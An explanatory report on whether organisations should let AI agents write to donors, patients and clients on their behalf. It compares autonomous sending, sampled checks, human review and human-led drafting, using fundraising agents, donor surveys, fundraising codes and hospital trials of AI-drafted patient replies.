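# Should organisations let AI agents write to people on their behalf, and where does human supervision fit?

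## Who drafts, who sends and who answers for a message

Charities, hospitals, law firms and shops now use artificial intelligence to write many of their letters, emails and texts. The software is usually a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to instructions. Its uses range from suggesting a better phrase to writing and sending replies while employees are asleep.

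Organisations are drawn to AI drafting partly by the volume of email. Fast Company's essay *Your AI is emailing my AI* cites a 2025 Microsoft count of 117 emails a day for the average worker. It also reports that the insurer Allstate had generative AI draft its claims correspondence, roughly 50,000 messages a day, and that the results were clearer and more empathetic than what its staff had been sending. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. The case for machine-written correspondence therefore includes better quality as well as saving time. The dispute is about what else a message needs when its recipient has to take a good deal on trust.

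*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an *AI agent* as a system that can perceive its environment and act on it in a goal-directed and autonomous way. For email, this means software that reads incoming mail or a database, works out what to do, and replies through a connection to the mail server. However, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says there is no clear consensus on what an agent is. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, with people doing less as the system controls more.

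In a *high-trust relationship*, one person relies on another's care, candour or judgement and cannot easily check it. A patient cannot tell how attentively the doctor read her test results, and a donor cannot trace her £50 through a hospital's accounts. Clients rely on therapists and lawyers in the same way.

*Disclosure* means telling the recipient that AI wrote the message or helped to write it. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) describes an experiment in which Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues showed people host profiles from the rental site Airbnb. Readers trusted the profiles equally whether they believed that humans had written them or that AI had helped. Once they heard that the set contained both kinds, they lost trust in any profile that seemed formulaic or odd. This hints that disclosure may matter because readers become suspicious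 when they don't know who wrote a text, though the experiment predates ChatGPT and a stranger's rental listing is very different from a letter about a death.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The person or organisation with *accountability* for a message must explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats accountability as part of delegation, so whoever hands over a task must also settle who has authority over it and who is responsible for the outcome.

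### Four arrangements

In *autonomous sending*, the AI system decides what to write and sends it without a person approving that message. In *sampled supervision*, a person sets rules and checks some messages, while the rest go out unread. In *human-in-the-loop review*, the AI system writes the message and a person must approve it before it goes out. In *human-at-your-side drafting*, the person who has the relationship with the recipient decides what to say and is the author, and the AI system helps with the wording. Some vendors already let customers choose among such arrangements in their software settings.

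| | Who starts the message | Who chooses its content | Who knows the recipient | If nobody acts | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous sending | The system, when something triggers it | The system, within its instructions | Nobody involved; the system has only the record | The message goes out | The organisation's, or that of an employee who has not read it |
| Sampled supervision | The system, under a person's rules | The system, except where a checker steps in | Usually nobody; the supervisor knows types of recipient | The message goes out unless a rule holds it | As above |
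| Human-in-the-loop review | Usually the system | The system; the reviewer may edit or refuse | The reviewer, perhaps | The draft waits | The reviewer's, or a colleague's |
| Human-at-your-side drafting | The person who holds the relationship | That person | That person | There is no message | That person's |

The column on inaction deserves attention because it shows what happens when staff are too busy to check messages. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible, like deleting a database, and drafting one as reversible, and they want stricter controls on irreversible acts. Under autonomous sending and sampled supervision, a busy week means that emails go out without anyone having checked them. Under the other two arrangements, emails go unsent, which is also a failure, but the office can still correct it the following week.

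### A letter to a widow

Suppose a woman gives £200 to a hospital charity in memory of her husband Robert, who died on one of the hospital's wards five weeks earlier. The charity's database records her name, his name, the amount and the date, but not what she told one of its fundraisers by phone beforehand. She said that Robert had waited most of a night for a bed, that she had complained about it, and that she was giving because of one nurse who sat with him.

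The AI system drafts a thank-you letter with several problems. It opens "Dear Robert" because the software took the name from the wrong field. It praises the excellent care he received from the moment he arrived, but doesn't mention the nurse, and it closes by inviting the recipient to become a monthly donor.

If the agent sends autonomously, she gets this letter within minutes. Had the greeting been right and the telephone call never happened, she would have had a decent letter the same day, where an understaffed charity might have taken a month. The charity can also anticipate some of the problems and instruct the agent never to ask for money in reply to a memorial gift. Fast Company warns against relying on such instructions, because an agent follows them "usually, not always", and recommends controls outside the agent, in the systems it touches. For example, the mailing software could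 block any appeal to a donor whose record names someone who has died. Such a block wouldn't help with the praise or the nurse, because the facts that make them wrong are not in any system.

Checking a sample of letters is better at catching repeated faults than isolated ones. If the supervisor reads one letter in twenty, chosen at random, she has a 5% chance of reading the widow's letter. But if the mistake with the name field affects 60 letters that month, her chance of reading at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. She will very likely find that fault and have it fixed, though only after many bereaved people have received letters addressed to the dead. The praise for Robert's care is wrong in only one letter, and that letter would look normal even if she read it.

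The supervisor can target checks instead of sampling blindly. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Google advises users of its office software that not every output needs a full review, and that checking should depend on the risk and the number of people affected. A charity that followed this advice would probably have a rule referring every memorial gift to a member of staff. That seems sensible, but the widow's letter would then come under review rather than sampled supervision.

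In human-in-the-loop review, a member of staff checks the draft. She corrects "Dear Robert" at once and, if she is tactful, deletes the monthly appeal. The sentence about excellent care is harder to catch because thousands of good letters contain one like it, and only somebody who knows about the call has a reason to delete it. If the reviewer is the fundraiser who took the call, she may well do so, as long as she thinks about how the widow will read the letter and doesn't only look for mistakes. Automation bias makes her more likely to miss it, and doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients have let errors through. The missing nurse is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to remember the nurse without a prompt from the draft.

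With human-at-your-side drafting, the fundraiser starts from the call. She types a few rough lines: thank her, say sorry about that night, mention the nurse, don't ask for anything. The software turns them into paragraphs, and she changes what sounds wrong. The letter mentions the nurse because the fundraiser's notes did. The praise could still appear, since language models often produce stock sentences, so she has to read the result carefully. Automation bias is still a risk, but a smaller one, because she can compare the text with something she already meant to say.

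The drawbacks of this arrangement are that it takes more time and that the widow hears nothing if the fundraiser is on leave. It also depends on somebody knowing the recipient. If the widow had donated through a web form and never telephoned, a fundraiser writing with help would have had the same four facts as the machine, and the fundraiser's authorship would have added much less.

### Forming a message and consenting to one

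A person who drafts a message with an AI agent's help decides what to say, while a reviewer consents to what the agent has written. The two can look the same on screen, because in both cases the person reads the text, perhaps changes a word, and presses "send". The mail server also records the same event.

One way to tell whether someone is writing a message or reviewing it is to imagine the software failing just before the draft appears. The fundraiser with the rough lines could still write to the widow, though less smoothly. A reviewer waiting for a draft would not yet have anything to say. The test also helps with a less clear case, where an employee types "write a warm thank-you to this donor" and sends what comes back. She started the message, but the system chose nearly everything in it, so she is reviewing it.

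A high school art teacher in California, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), uses a chatbot to write notes to parents but decides the substance herself. She scribbles down what she wants to tell them, tells the chatbot what tone to take, rereads the result and has it edited again if it is not quite right. She says she gets fewer complaints. She has still handed over some of the tone, which is part of what a parent hears.

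The same person can slip from writing with AI help to reviewing what the AI has written, without changing tools. Fast Company quotes an estate agent who runs nine inboxes with AI and admits, "I am guilty of letting it think for me." An organisation that has adopted AI only to help staff draft may therefore have staff who at times only review the AI's drafts, with no record of the difference.

If the reviewer approves exactly the letter she would have written herself, the widow reads the same words either way. But the reviewer might not notice the missing nurse. The widow may also ring back to ask why the letter said what it did. A reviewer who only approved the message can explain why she let it pass, but she can't give the reasons behind it as she could if she had formed it herself. The charity is accountable in both cases, but it has a worse answer to give when she only approved the message.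 The widow's case cannot settle whether recipients mind how a letter came about when its words are faultless.

### An unsettled vocabulary

None of these names has a fixed meaning outside this discussion. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) says that who the humans are, what the loop is and where people fit into it all remain open. SD Times, a trade publication for software developers, says the meaning of the phrase has changed. In the automated systems of the 1980s, people in the loop defined the goals, the thresholds and what counted as failure, whereas now the model generates output, a person looks for mistakes and the agent carries on. The older sense survives in places. *What is human-in-the-loop in legal drafting*, from the document automation company Avvoka, uses the term for lawyers who design and control the system that produces the documents, and expressly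 rejects the idea of a lawyer tidying up at the end. Two law firms could therefore both promise a client a "human in the loop" and mean different safeguards.

Others want to drop the phrase "human in the loop" or reverse it. Lister (2026), in a talk at a WordPress conference, called it "a comfort phrase", a checkbox where there should be a choice about who does what. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) proposed the reverse wording, so that people stay in charge and consult the machine. Solicitors Journal sorts legal drafting by who thinks and who writes, beginning with a model in which AI does both, which is close to the distinction between forming and consenting. Fast Company's spectrum runs from "assisted" work, where the person creates and the machine polishes, through "delegated" work, where the machine drafts and the person skims and sends, to "represented" work, where an agent conducts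 the whole exchange. These correspond fairly well to drafting with help, hurried review and autonomous sending, but the spectrum does not include sampled supervision.

"Human at your side" does not appear to be an established term. Here it means only a person who holds the relationship and writes with a machine's help, as defined above.

### How common AI-written correspondence is

The best recent figures come from the United States. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports Gallup polling from the second quarter of 2026, in which 52% of employees used AI in their jobs and 51% of those users used it for writing and editing, or about 27% of all employees. Fast Company's subheading, that half of US workers write their messages with AI, nearly doubles that share. The writing and editing figure does not separate letters from reports and other documents. TechInformed reports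 that 30% of office workers use AI to write email, based on a June 2026 survey of 2,000 people. Fyxer, which sells an AI email assistant, paid for the survey.

These surveys do not separate the four arrangements, and the evidence on that point is indirect. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. But the survey covered ten kinds of work, including data analysis, and workers may have read a draft carefully and changed little because it was good. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It found that writing was the most common work-related use, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarising the paper, notes that about two-thirds of those writing requests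 asked for changes to existing text, which suggests that people often arrive with something already written. But that count includes summaries and critiques, and it covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the software that charities and hospitals build into their donor databases and patient portals.

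## AI fundraisers that write to donors on their own

Charities depend on their donors' trust. The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* reports a survey in which nearly 70% of participants said trusting a charity before donating was essential, but only about 20% had high trust in charities. Some American universities, hospitals and charities now let AI agents write to their donors and send the messages without a person approving them first. Most public evidence concerns one product, the "virtual engagement officer" from the software company Givzey.

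The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024) reports that Givzey tried an AI fundraising agent on 119 donors to William & Mary and the College of Charleston in the summer of 2024, and 13 gifts worth $3,400 followed. Thirteen institutions, most of them universities, then paid to join an 18-month trial. Donors had to opt in, and the agent told them that it was not a real person. Adam Martel, Givzey's chief executive, said that fundraisers at the institutions were reviewing the messages at that stage. The most common fault was a wrong name, such as a letter to one spouse when the couple had asked for letters to both, which almost any reviewer would catch.

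### How the agent chooses and sends its messages

Each agent has a portfolio of about 1,000 donors. A portfolio is the set of donors that one fundraiser, or "gift officer", looks after. The agent writes texts and emails, produces videos of a talking avatar, orders notes handwritten by a robot, and answers replies. It draws on material approved by the institution and can read the donor database. NonProfit PRO's *Givzey autonomous frontline fundraiser gains memory with Blackbaud integration* reports that this access lets it answer donors' questions about their own past gifts. Outside events prompt some messages. For instance, when a graduate marks himself on LinkedIn as looking for work, the agent can offer to introduce him to the careers office.

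The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) shows how much Wren, William & Mary's AI fundraiser, decides on its own. When the university gained the highest US classification for research universities, Wren started telling donors. Several wrote back to ask what the status meant and how the university would keep it, and Wren replied almost immediately with examples of work on campus.

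By then at least one institution had stopped reviewing messages in advance. Susan Lewers, who supervises an agent called Scarlet at the Illinois Institute of Technology, does not approve its emails before they go out, because she wouldn't ask to read her gift officers' emails either. But she added her own email address and phone number to Scarlet's portfolio so that she receives what donors receive, and she sometimes writes to it to see how it responds. Scarlet also sends her a weekly report, and she can tell it to promote a particular event.

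At the end of the year, Scarlet made a video and texted it to everyone in its portfolio before Lewers had seen it. She had "a moment of panic", then watched it and found a short, pleasant review of the year made entirely from approved content. The restriction to approved content kept out anything false or embarrassing, but it could not stop the agent from sending the video to the rare recipient whom a cheerful review would hurt, such as the parent of a student who had died that autumn.

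Lewers's comparison with her colleagues is reasonable for a single email to a single donor. It fits the video less well, because in most offices an employee who made a video for a whole portfolio of donors would show it to somebody before sending it. Her arrangement falls between autonomous sending and sampled supervision. The copies she receives let her spot a bad mass message, but only after it has gone out. They do not include the agent's replies to other donors, where mistakes are most likely to depend on who the donor is.

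According to the company's launch announcement, *Version2 Launches with AI Lab* in Journal of Cyber Policy, the agent introduces itself as a virtual fundraiser for a named organisation and asks permission to communicate. But Scarlet also appears on the "Meet the Team" page, and Wren sends birthday greetings and gets holiday wishes in return. A donor can know that Wren is software and still come to treat it as someone at the university.

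### What the agents have raised

The totals below are Givzey's own and unaudited. The averages come from dividing them.

| Period | Raised | Per gift | Per donor | Per agent or client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, summer 2024 (119 donors, 13 gifts) | $3,400 | $262 | $29 | |
| October 2024 to May 2025 (35,000 donors) | $1 million | | $29 | |
| October 2024 to July 2025 (50 institutions) | $2 million | | | $40,000 per institution |
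| One year, apparently to late 2025 (about 150 agents, 80,000 donors, 25,000 gifts) | Over $4 million | $160 | $50 | $27,000 per agent |
| October 2024 to March 2026 | Over $10 million | | | |
| October 2024 to about August 2026 (over 250 deployments) | Over $20 million | | | $80,000 per deployment |

The one-year figures, from The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*, are the most informative because they give agents, donors and gifts together. They show many modest gifts. In 2024 Givzey hoped to charge $15,000 to $20,000 for the product, so an agent that raised $27,000 would have brought in between 1.3 and 1.8 times its price. Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*, which contains the $20 million claim, reports a much higher average return, about fourfold a year. Many of the 150 agents had probably worked for only part of the year, which would explain some of the difference,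 and the price may have changed.

Results also varied widely around the averages. One gift of $42,000 was about 260 times the average. Bucknell University, one of fifty clients, raised more than $250,000 of the first $2 million, or over an eighth.

The largest gift raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether it should count as money raised. Givzey (2026) announced in a March press release that its agent had closed a $100,000 contribution to La Salle University. In an April release, Givzey (2026) described the contribution as a bequest (a gift in a will) that the university learned of through the agent's correspondence with a loyal donor. Learning of a bequest is useful to a university, but the donor seems to have made the decision before the agent got in touch, and a bequest pays out only after the donor dies.

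The main weakness in the figures is that they have no control group. To measure what an agent adds, an institution could randomly assign half of 2,000 similar donors to the agent, send the other half the usual letters, and compare everything the two groups gave over a year by any route. Dan Frezza, who runs fundraising at the College of Charleston, wanted something like this in 2024, to compare the agent with "what a normal world would have otherwise looked like". Without such a comparison, the agent gets the credit for gifts that would have arrived anyway. Martel himself says that the agent is replacing a lot of direct mail (printed appeals sent by post), which also raises money. Pulse 2.0 reports that about 43% of the donors whom the agents engaged gave more than in the previous year, but some donors increase their gifts every year anyway, and the ones who respond to an agent are likely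 to be the keenest.

Martel also cites an opt-out rate of 0.1%, which on 80,000 donors would be 80 people. If the figure is right, very few donors object strongly enough to opt out, which is evidence against the fear that they would leave in large numbers. It doesn't show that the others liked the messages or read them. Somebody who ignores an email has no need to opt out, and a donor who feels put off may give elsewhere. If donors still have to opt in, as they did in 2024, the figure also excludes the people most likely to object.

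### The donors who hear from nobody

Martel's main argument is that his agents write to people who would otherwise hear from no one. In 2024 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fundraisers manage 10 to 20% of donors, but the figure in the later NonProfit Times account is 2 to 3%. William & Mary's numbers are more useful. Matthew Lambert, who runs its fundraising, said that more than 30,000 people had given in the previous year and that his staff had managed "meaningful interaction" with only 10,000, which leaves some 20,000 donors with a form letter or nothing. He also had 40 fundraising jobs that he couldn't fill. Martel says the most common reply to the agent is a thank-you from someone who says they haven't heard from the organisation in years. He adds that they probably have, but only through mass mailings that made no impression.

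This argument is strong but limited. The person who writes a form letter doesn't know the recipient either. If the widow in the earlier example had given through a web form and never telephoned, she would have lost nothing by getting an agent's letter instead of a mail-merged one, and she could have asked the agent a question and got an answer.

However, the argument works only if the donors given to the agent would otherwise have had nobody assigned to them. William & Mary began with such people, giving Wren those who had never donated or who seemed unlikely to give much, partly so that a mistake would do little damage. Lambert now thinks this was too cautious, and he advises other institutions to "give them really good donors". Martel attributes Bucknell's success to the great donors in its portfolio, and Illinois Tech wanted Scarlet to write to likely major donors from the outset. A charity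 assigns a gift officer to people like these when it has one to spare. Lambert's advice may well raise more money, but it moves the agent away from the neglected donors it was meant to reach.

In his defence, with 40 vacancies some good donors have no gift officer either, and both universities want the agent to hand promising donors over to a person. Emily Groccia, a vice president at Givzey, says the agents do most for donors who have no assigned officer. But the company also expects its agents to bring in gifts of $500,000 and then $1 million, and it is hard to believe that many universities would leave a potential million-dollar donor without a human contact.

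The shortage of fundraisers also only partly supports Martel's argument, because it explains why nobody has time to write to all these donors but not why nobody can read what the agent writes. Givzey says that the version of its agent that deals with gifts in wills needs 10 to 15 minutes of a manager's time per week for 1,000 people. That is 31 to 47 seconds per donor over a year, which is too little to review the correspondence. Yet Lewers describes a typical weekly report in which Scarlet had contacted 100 people. At a minute each, a member of staff could read 100 short messages in an hour and 40 minutes. A minute may not be enough to notice that a sentence is wrong for a particular donor, but it is enough to stop a letter to the wrong spouse. A charity with one agent could probably find that time, though one with ten agents would need someone working about half-time. The number of unserved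 donors is therefore a good reason to let AI draft the letters, but it justifies sending them unread only where staff don't have even that much time.

### Persuasion without judgement

Nathan Chappell, then an executive at the fundraising data firm DonorSearch, gave the Chronicle a different objection in 2024. He imagined a bot that had read every book on psychology and consumer behaviour and was far better than any human at convincing people. That bot, he said, "wouldn't know the difference between asking someone for money and manipulating someone to give." He was predicting that AI will out-persuade human fundraisers and claiming that it lacks the judgement to know when to stop.

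Chappell's prediction was mostly a guess at the time. It now has some support from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. For its final study, the team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. It randomly assigned 2,888 online participants to text with a canvasser, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral subject. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The team instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

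After talking for about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

People part more easily with a pound they have just received as a bonus than with £200 of savings. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect of either kind of conversation on participants' decisions about a new donation. The canvassers were also strangers to the people they wrote to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and donors know and trust a good gift officer.

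It is also unclear how far the result applies to email. In the team's earlier studies of political opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while expert debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. They concluded that its advantage came largely from the amount of information it gave. They didn't repeat the donation study under the same limits, so nobody knows whether an agent that writes once a fortnight would still have that advantage. The donation result seems more relevant to the live text exchanges that Givzey's agents also have with donors.

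None of this shows that the AI manipulated anyone. Good fundraisers tell people truthfully what their money will do. But participants in the opinion studies could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate claims were about as persuasive. That should worry a charity, because it makes a donor's own scepticism a poor safeguard, so whoever sends the message has to check it. *Who's asking?*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, raises a smaller concern. It reports that people were more willing to donate when an AI fundraiser spoke in the first person, although the third person worked better for human fundraisers. A charity that tests its messages for income will therefore have a reason to make its agent sound like a person.

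The claim about judgement is harder to test, and much of that judgement is about when not to ask. Suppose a man of 78 starts answering the agent every few days and makes a small gift each time. Measured by revenue, this is a success. A human gift officer might wonder whether he was lonely or becoming confused, and might phone his daughter or stop asking. Groccia argues that charities should judge AI by whether it raises money independently, and says that the agent, like a human gift officer, is "accountable to revenue". A charity can measure an agent by revenue, but it cannot hold the agent responsible for a letter that goes wrong.

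Charities can write some of this judgement into rules, such as having the software alert staff when a donor gives five times in a month. Such rules are well worth having, but they cover only the situations that someone anticipated, and a gift officer's judgement is most useful in the others.

### A relationship that nobody holds

Donors tell fundraisers private things. Frezza says he has sometimes left such details out of the record because they were too personal. Givzey's trial recorded every interaction, and he was unsure how to keep sensitive details out. The difficulty goes beyond privacy. If a donor tells Wren, rather than a gift officer, that her husband is dying, perhaps no person at the university will know, even if the database holds the fact and the next message takes account of it.

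An AI agent is better than a form letter because it can keep up a conversation, but this also leads donors to suppose that a person is writing to them. Few donors have minded that direct mail isn't written to them personally, but a form letter doesn't invite them to confide in anyone. Disclosure in the first message reduces the problem, though a donor can forget it over a year of birthday greetings. Handing the donor over to a member of staff would solve the problem if it happened when she said something that mattered to her. Illinois Tech says it aims to hand donors over once the agent has prepared them for a major gift, which may happen much later or not at all.

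### What the sellers recommend

Companies in this market tend to recommend the amount of human checking that suits their own products. Martel distinguishes "AI enablement" from "autonomous AI". Enablement tools help a fundraiser work faster, but she has to change her habits and act on the software's suggestions, which he says can take an organisation months or years. Autonomous AI starts and finishes the work itself. Martel's previous company, Gravyty, sold enablement tools, and he now sells autonomous AI. Part of the delay he complains of is the time a person takes to decide whether to send a message.

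GiveCampus sells fundraising software to schools and universities. Its *Agentic AI Fundraising Doesn't Mean All or Nothing Control* (2026) describes an agent with three settings. Under "Assistant", a person approves every message, which is human-in-the-loop review. Under "Supervised", a person reviews a sample of messages, and the agent checks with her before acting in situations she has flagged. Under "Autonomous", the agent drafts, sends and replies alone, within rules the school has set. The school can have the agent pause whenever a donor replies, or only when the reply has a negative tone or a gift is far larger than the last one.

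These controls are more useful than a single switch, but the finer ones depend on the software recognising an important moment. If a widow writes "Thank you, Robert would have been so pleased", the software might register only the positive tone and carry on without alerting staff. A rule that made it pause after every reply would prevent this, but would give staff more work.

GiveCampus also expects schools to start with "Assistant" and loosen control as they gain confidence, but that confidence can be misplaced. If a fundraiser reads 300 messages and finds no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at three divided by the number checked). At that rate, a school that had stopped checking and sent 100 messages a week would send about one with a serious mistake every week.

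Chappell is now chief AI officer at Virtuous, another fundraising software company, so he too has a product to sell. In Virtuous' *Why "Human in the Loop" Is No Longer Enough for Nonprofit AI*, he asks whether a machine-made gesture of connection is "a counterfeit of generosity". He recommends Virtuous Momentum, which drafts messages in a gift officer's voice but never sends them. The officer edits and signs the draft and, he says, remains its author.

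That description is a little generous. An officer who approves what Momentum has written is doing human-in-the-loop review, unless she had decided what to say before she saw the draft. Chappell himself describes an officer with 40 AI-drafted notes and 20 minutes before her next meeting, which leaves 30 seconds a note. His conditions for a meaningful review include knowing the donor's history. Momentum does nothing to prevent such haste, but it does guarantee that if the officer runs out of time altogether, the donor gets no letter rather than one that no officer has read.

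### What donors say they want

The newest survey of donors is *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026), which questioned 1,020 US donors in September 2026. Chappell and Cherian Koshy, who has also worked for a fundraising software firm, paid for it themselves. When asked which uses of AI by charities concerned them, 70.2% of donors selected "AI bots portrayed as humans representing a charity", compared with 36.1% who chose AI-powered support chatbots and 32.0% who chose AI-generated content for appeals or reports. If a charity announced that it used AI, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give and 11.0% said they would be more likely.

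The share who would be less likely to give has hardly changed since 2024, even though donors have become more familiar with AI. In the first of these surveys, reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Do Donors Feel About A.I.?* (2024), 31% of 1,006 donors said they would be less likely to give. Between the two surveys, the share who called themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. The data need some caution, because the Chronicle reports that 86% of the 2024 respondents thought transparency about AI very or somewhat important, whereas Chappell and Koshy's article for the grant-making charity Fidelity Charitable, *Donor perceptions of AI*, gives 93% for the same question.

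It is unclear whether the 70.2% were objecting to anything like Scarlet. A "bot portrayed as human" could mean a machine that pretends to be a person, which Scarlet does not do, or a machine with a face, a first name and a place on the staff page, all of which Scarlet has. Among donors aged 60 to 75, 77.9% were concerned, yet Martel says that people between 50 and 70 engage with his agents the most. Donors may dislike the idea more than the experience, or those who dislike it may not reply and so never appear in his figures, or both.

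In another survey, reported in *Wise Giving Wednesday* by Give.org, which evaluates US charities, 55% of participants said they would be discouraged from giving if they knew that no member of staff had verified an appeal containing AI-generated images. The question was about images, and disapproval was the likely answer, since few people would say they preferred an unchecked appeal. Still, the result is one of the few pieces of evidence that donors care about human checking as well as disclosure. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior*, a 2026 set of experiments, found that disclosure itself reduced willingness to donate.

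### What the fundraising codes require

The Association of Fundraising Professionals' *AFP Code of Ethical Standards* (2023), the leading American code, does not mention AI. It requires accurate communications and directs fundraisers to safeguard donors' interests, although their primary responsibility is to their organisations. It also forbids paying fundraisers a percentage of what they raise, presumably because such pay would tempt them to press donors too hard. Givzey's agents earn no commission, but a charity that judges an agent by revenue alone creates some of the same pressure.

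The Association of Fundraising Professionals' *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024) covers the results fundraisers report as well as the letters they send. Fundraisers must use accurate and consistent accounting methods when they state what they have raised. The code's longer guidelines add that it is unethical for members, who include businesses, to knowingly overstate what their products can do. Their advice on generative AI, given under intellectual property, is that members should properly cite material made with it. This leaves open whether a person must read a message before it goes to a donor.

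The British Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, from December 2025, makes charities responsible for any output that AI generates in whole or in part. It says charities should have a process for a person to check the accuracy, fairness and legality of AI-generated content before the charity uses it. They should also monitor and audit uses "where there is no immediate human oversight", such as chatbots and telephone voicebots.

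Either provision could apply to an agent like Scarlet. Monitoring might be enough when it answers a donor's question, as a chatbot does, but when it writes to a donor unprompted it is producing fundraising content, and on the plainest reading a person should check that content before it goes out. Lewers's year-end video would not meet that requirement. The guidance does not bind an American university, and a British charity might argue that approving the source material in advance counts as a process for checking. That argument seems weak, because an agent can still write a bad letter from approved facts, and the guidance refers to "any content generated by AI".

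The regulator asks charities to be transparent about their use of AI in proportion to the risk of misleading donors. Kieron James, a member of its board, explains in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising* that not every use needs a label and that the regulator is neutral on whether charities should use AI. A fundraiser who uses AI to polish a letter would probably not need a label, but a charity whose agent has a human name and face would need a clear one.

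UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* reports that in September 2026 the regulator also said it expects companies that sell and recommend these tools to take account of its guidance in their advice, although it has no power over them. A charity that follows a vendor's advice and lets an agent send letters that no one at the charity has read will therefore have to answer for those letters itself.

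## Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients

Britain's Fundraising Regulator asks for a human check, but this protects the recipient only if the checker notices what is wrong. Most of the evidence on how often checkers do so comes from medicine, where doctors and nurses at several large hospitals have reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients since 2023.

Patients write through a *patient portal*, a secure website or app linked to their medical records. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90% of US health systems offer one. The number of messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians often answer them after hours, and researchers have linked this workload to burnout.

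### How a draft reaches the inbox

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Stanford's hospital used in one of the first trials. When a patient's message arrived, software from Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records, passed it to a language model that sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own instructions. The software added some facts from the record, such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from her last clinic visit. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a reply. A clinician who opened the message saw the draft alongside it and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

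If she started with the draft, she could change as much of it as she liked. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The system required clinicians to review a draft before sending it.

Checking these drafts is a form of human-in-the-loop review, and the conditions ought to suit it. The doctor has years of training, is professionally responsible for the reply and can look at the patient's record. But she sees the AI's draft before she has decided on her own answer, and she will still remember it even if she clicks "start blank reply".

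### Early trials and later ones

In a five-week study at Stanford in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the AI drafts available to them. Their average reply time rose by 12 seconds from about four minutes and 20 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The clinicians felt less burdened even though they ignored the tool four times out of five. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their average score for exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. Those are large improvements for a tool used so little. However, only 73 clinicians answered both surveys and the trial had no comparison group, so the novelty of the tool or the enthusiasm of those who replied may explain part of the change.

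Later trials found similar results. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that staff at nine Colorado clinics used 12% of 21,323 drafts. Nurses liked the drafts much more than doctors did, possibly because doctors receive the harder messages. Only 12 of the 43 doctors and advanced practitioners who answered the survey agreed that the drafts carried a minimal risk of giving incorrect information.

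In Groningen, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. But more than half of those replies kept less than a tenth of the draft's wording, so drafts contributed substantially to only about a quarter of all messages sent. Clinicians who made real use of a draft spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds, against 88 for a blank reply) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds against 34). The total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds.

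TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds a reply at New York University, a small gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the broadest summary in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. They found low adoption in real-world pilots, a near-universal need for edits, and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

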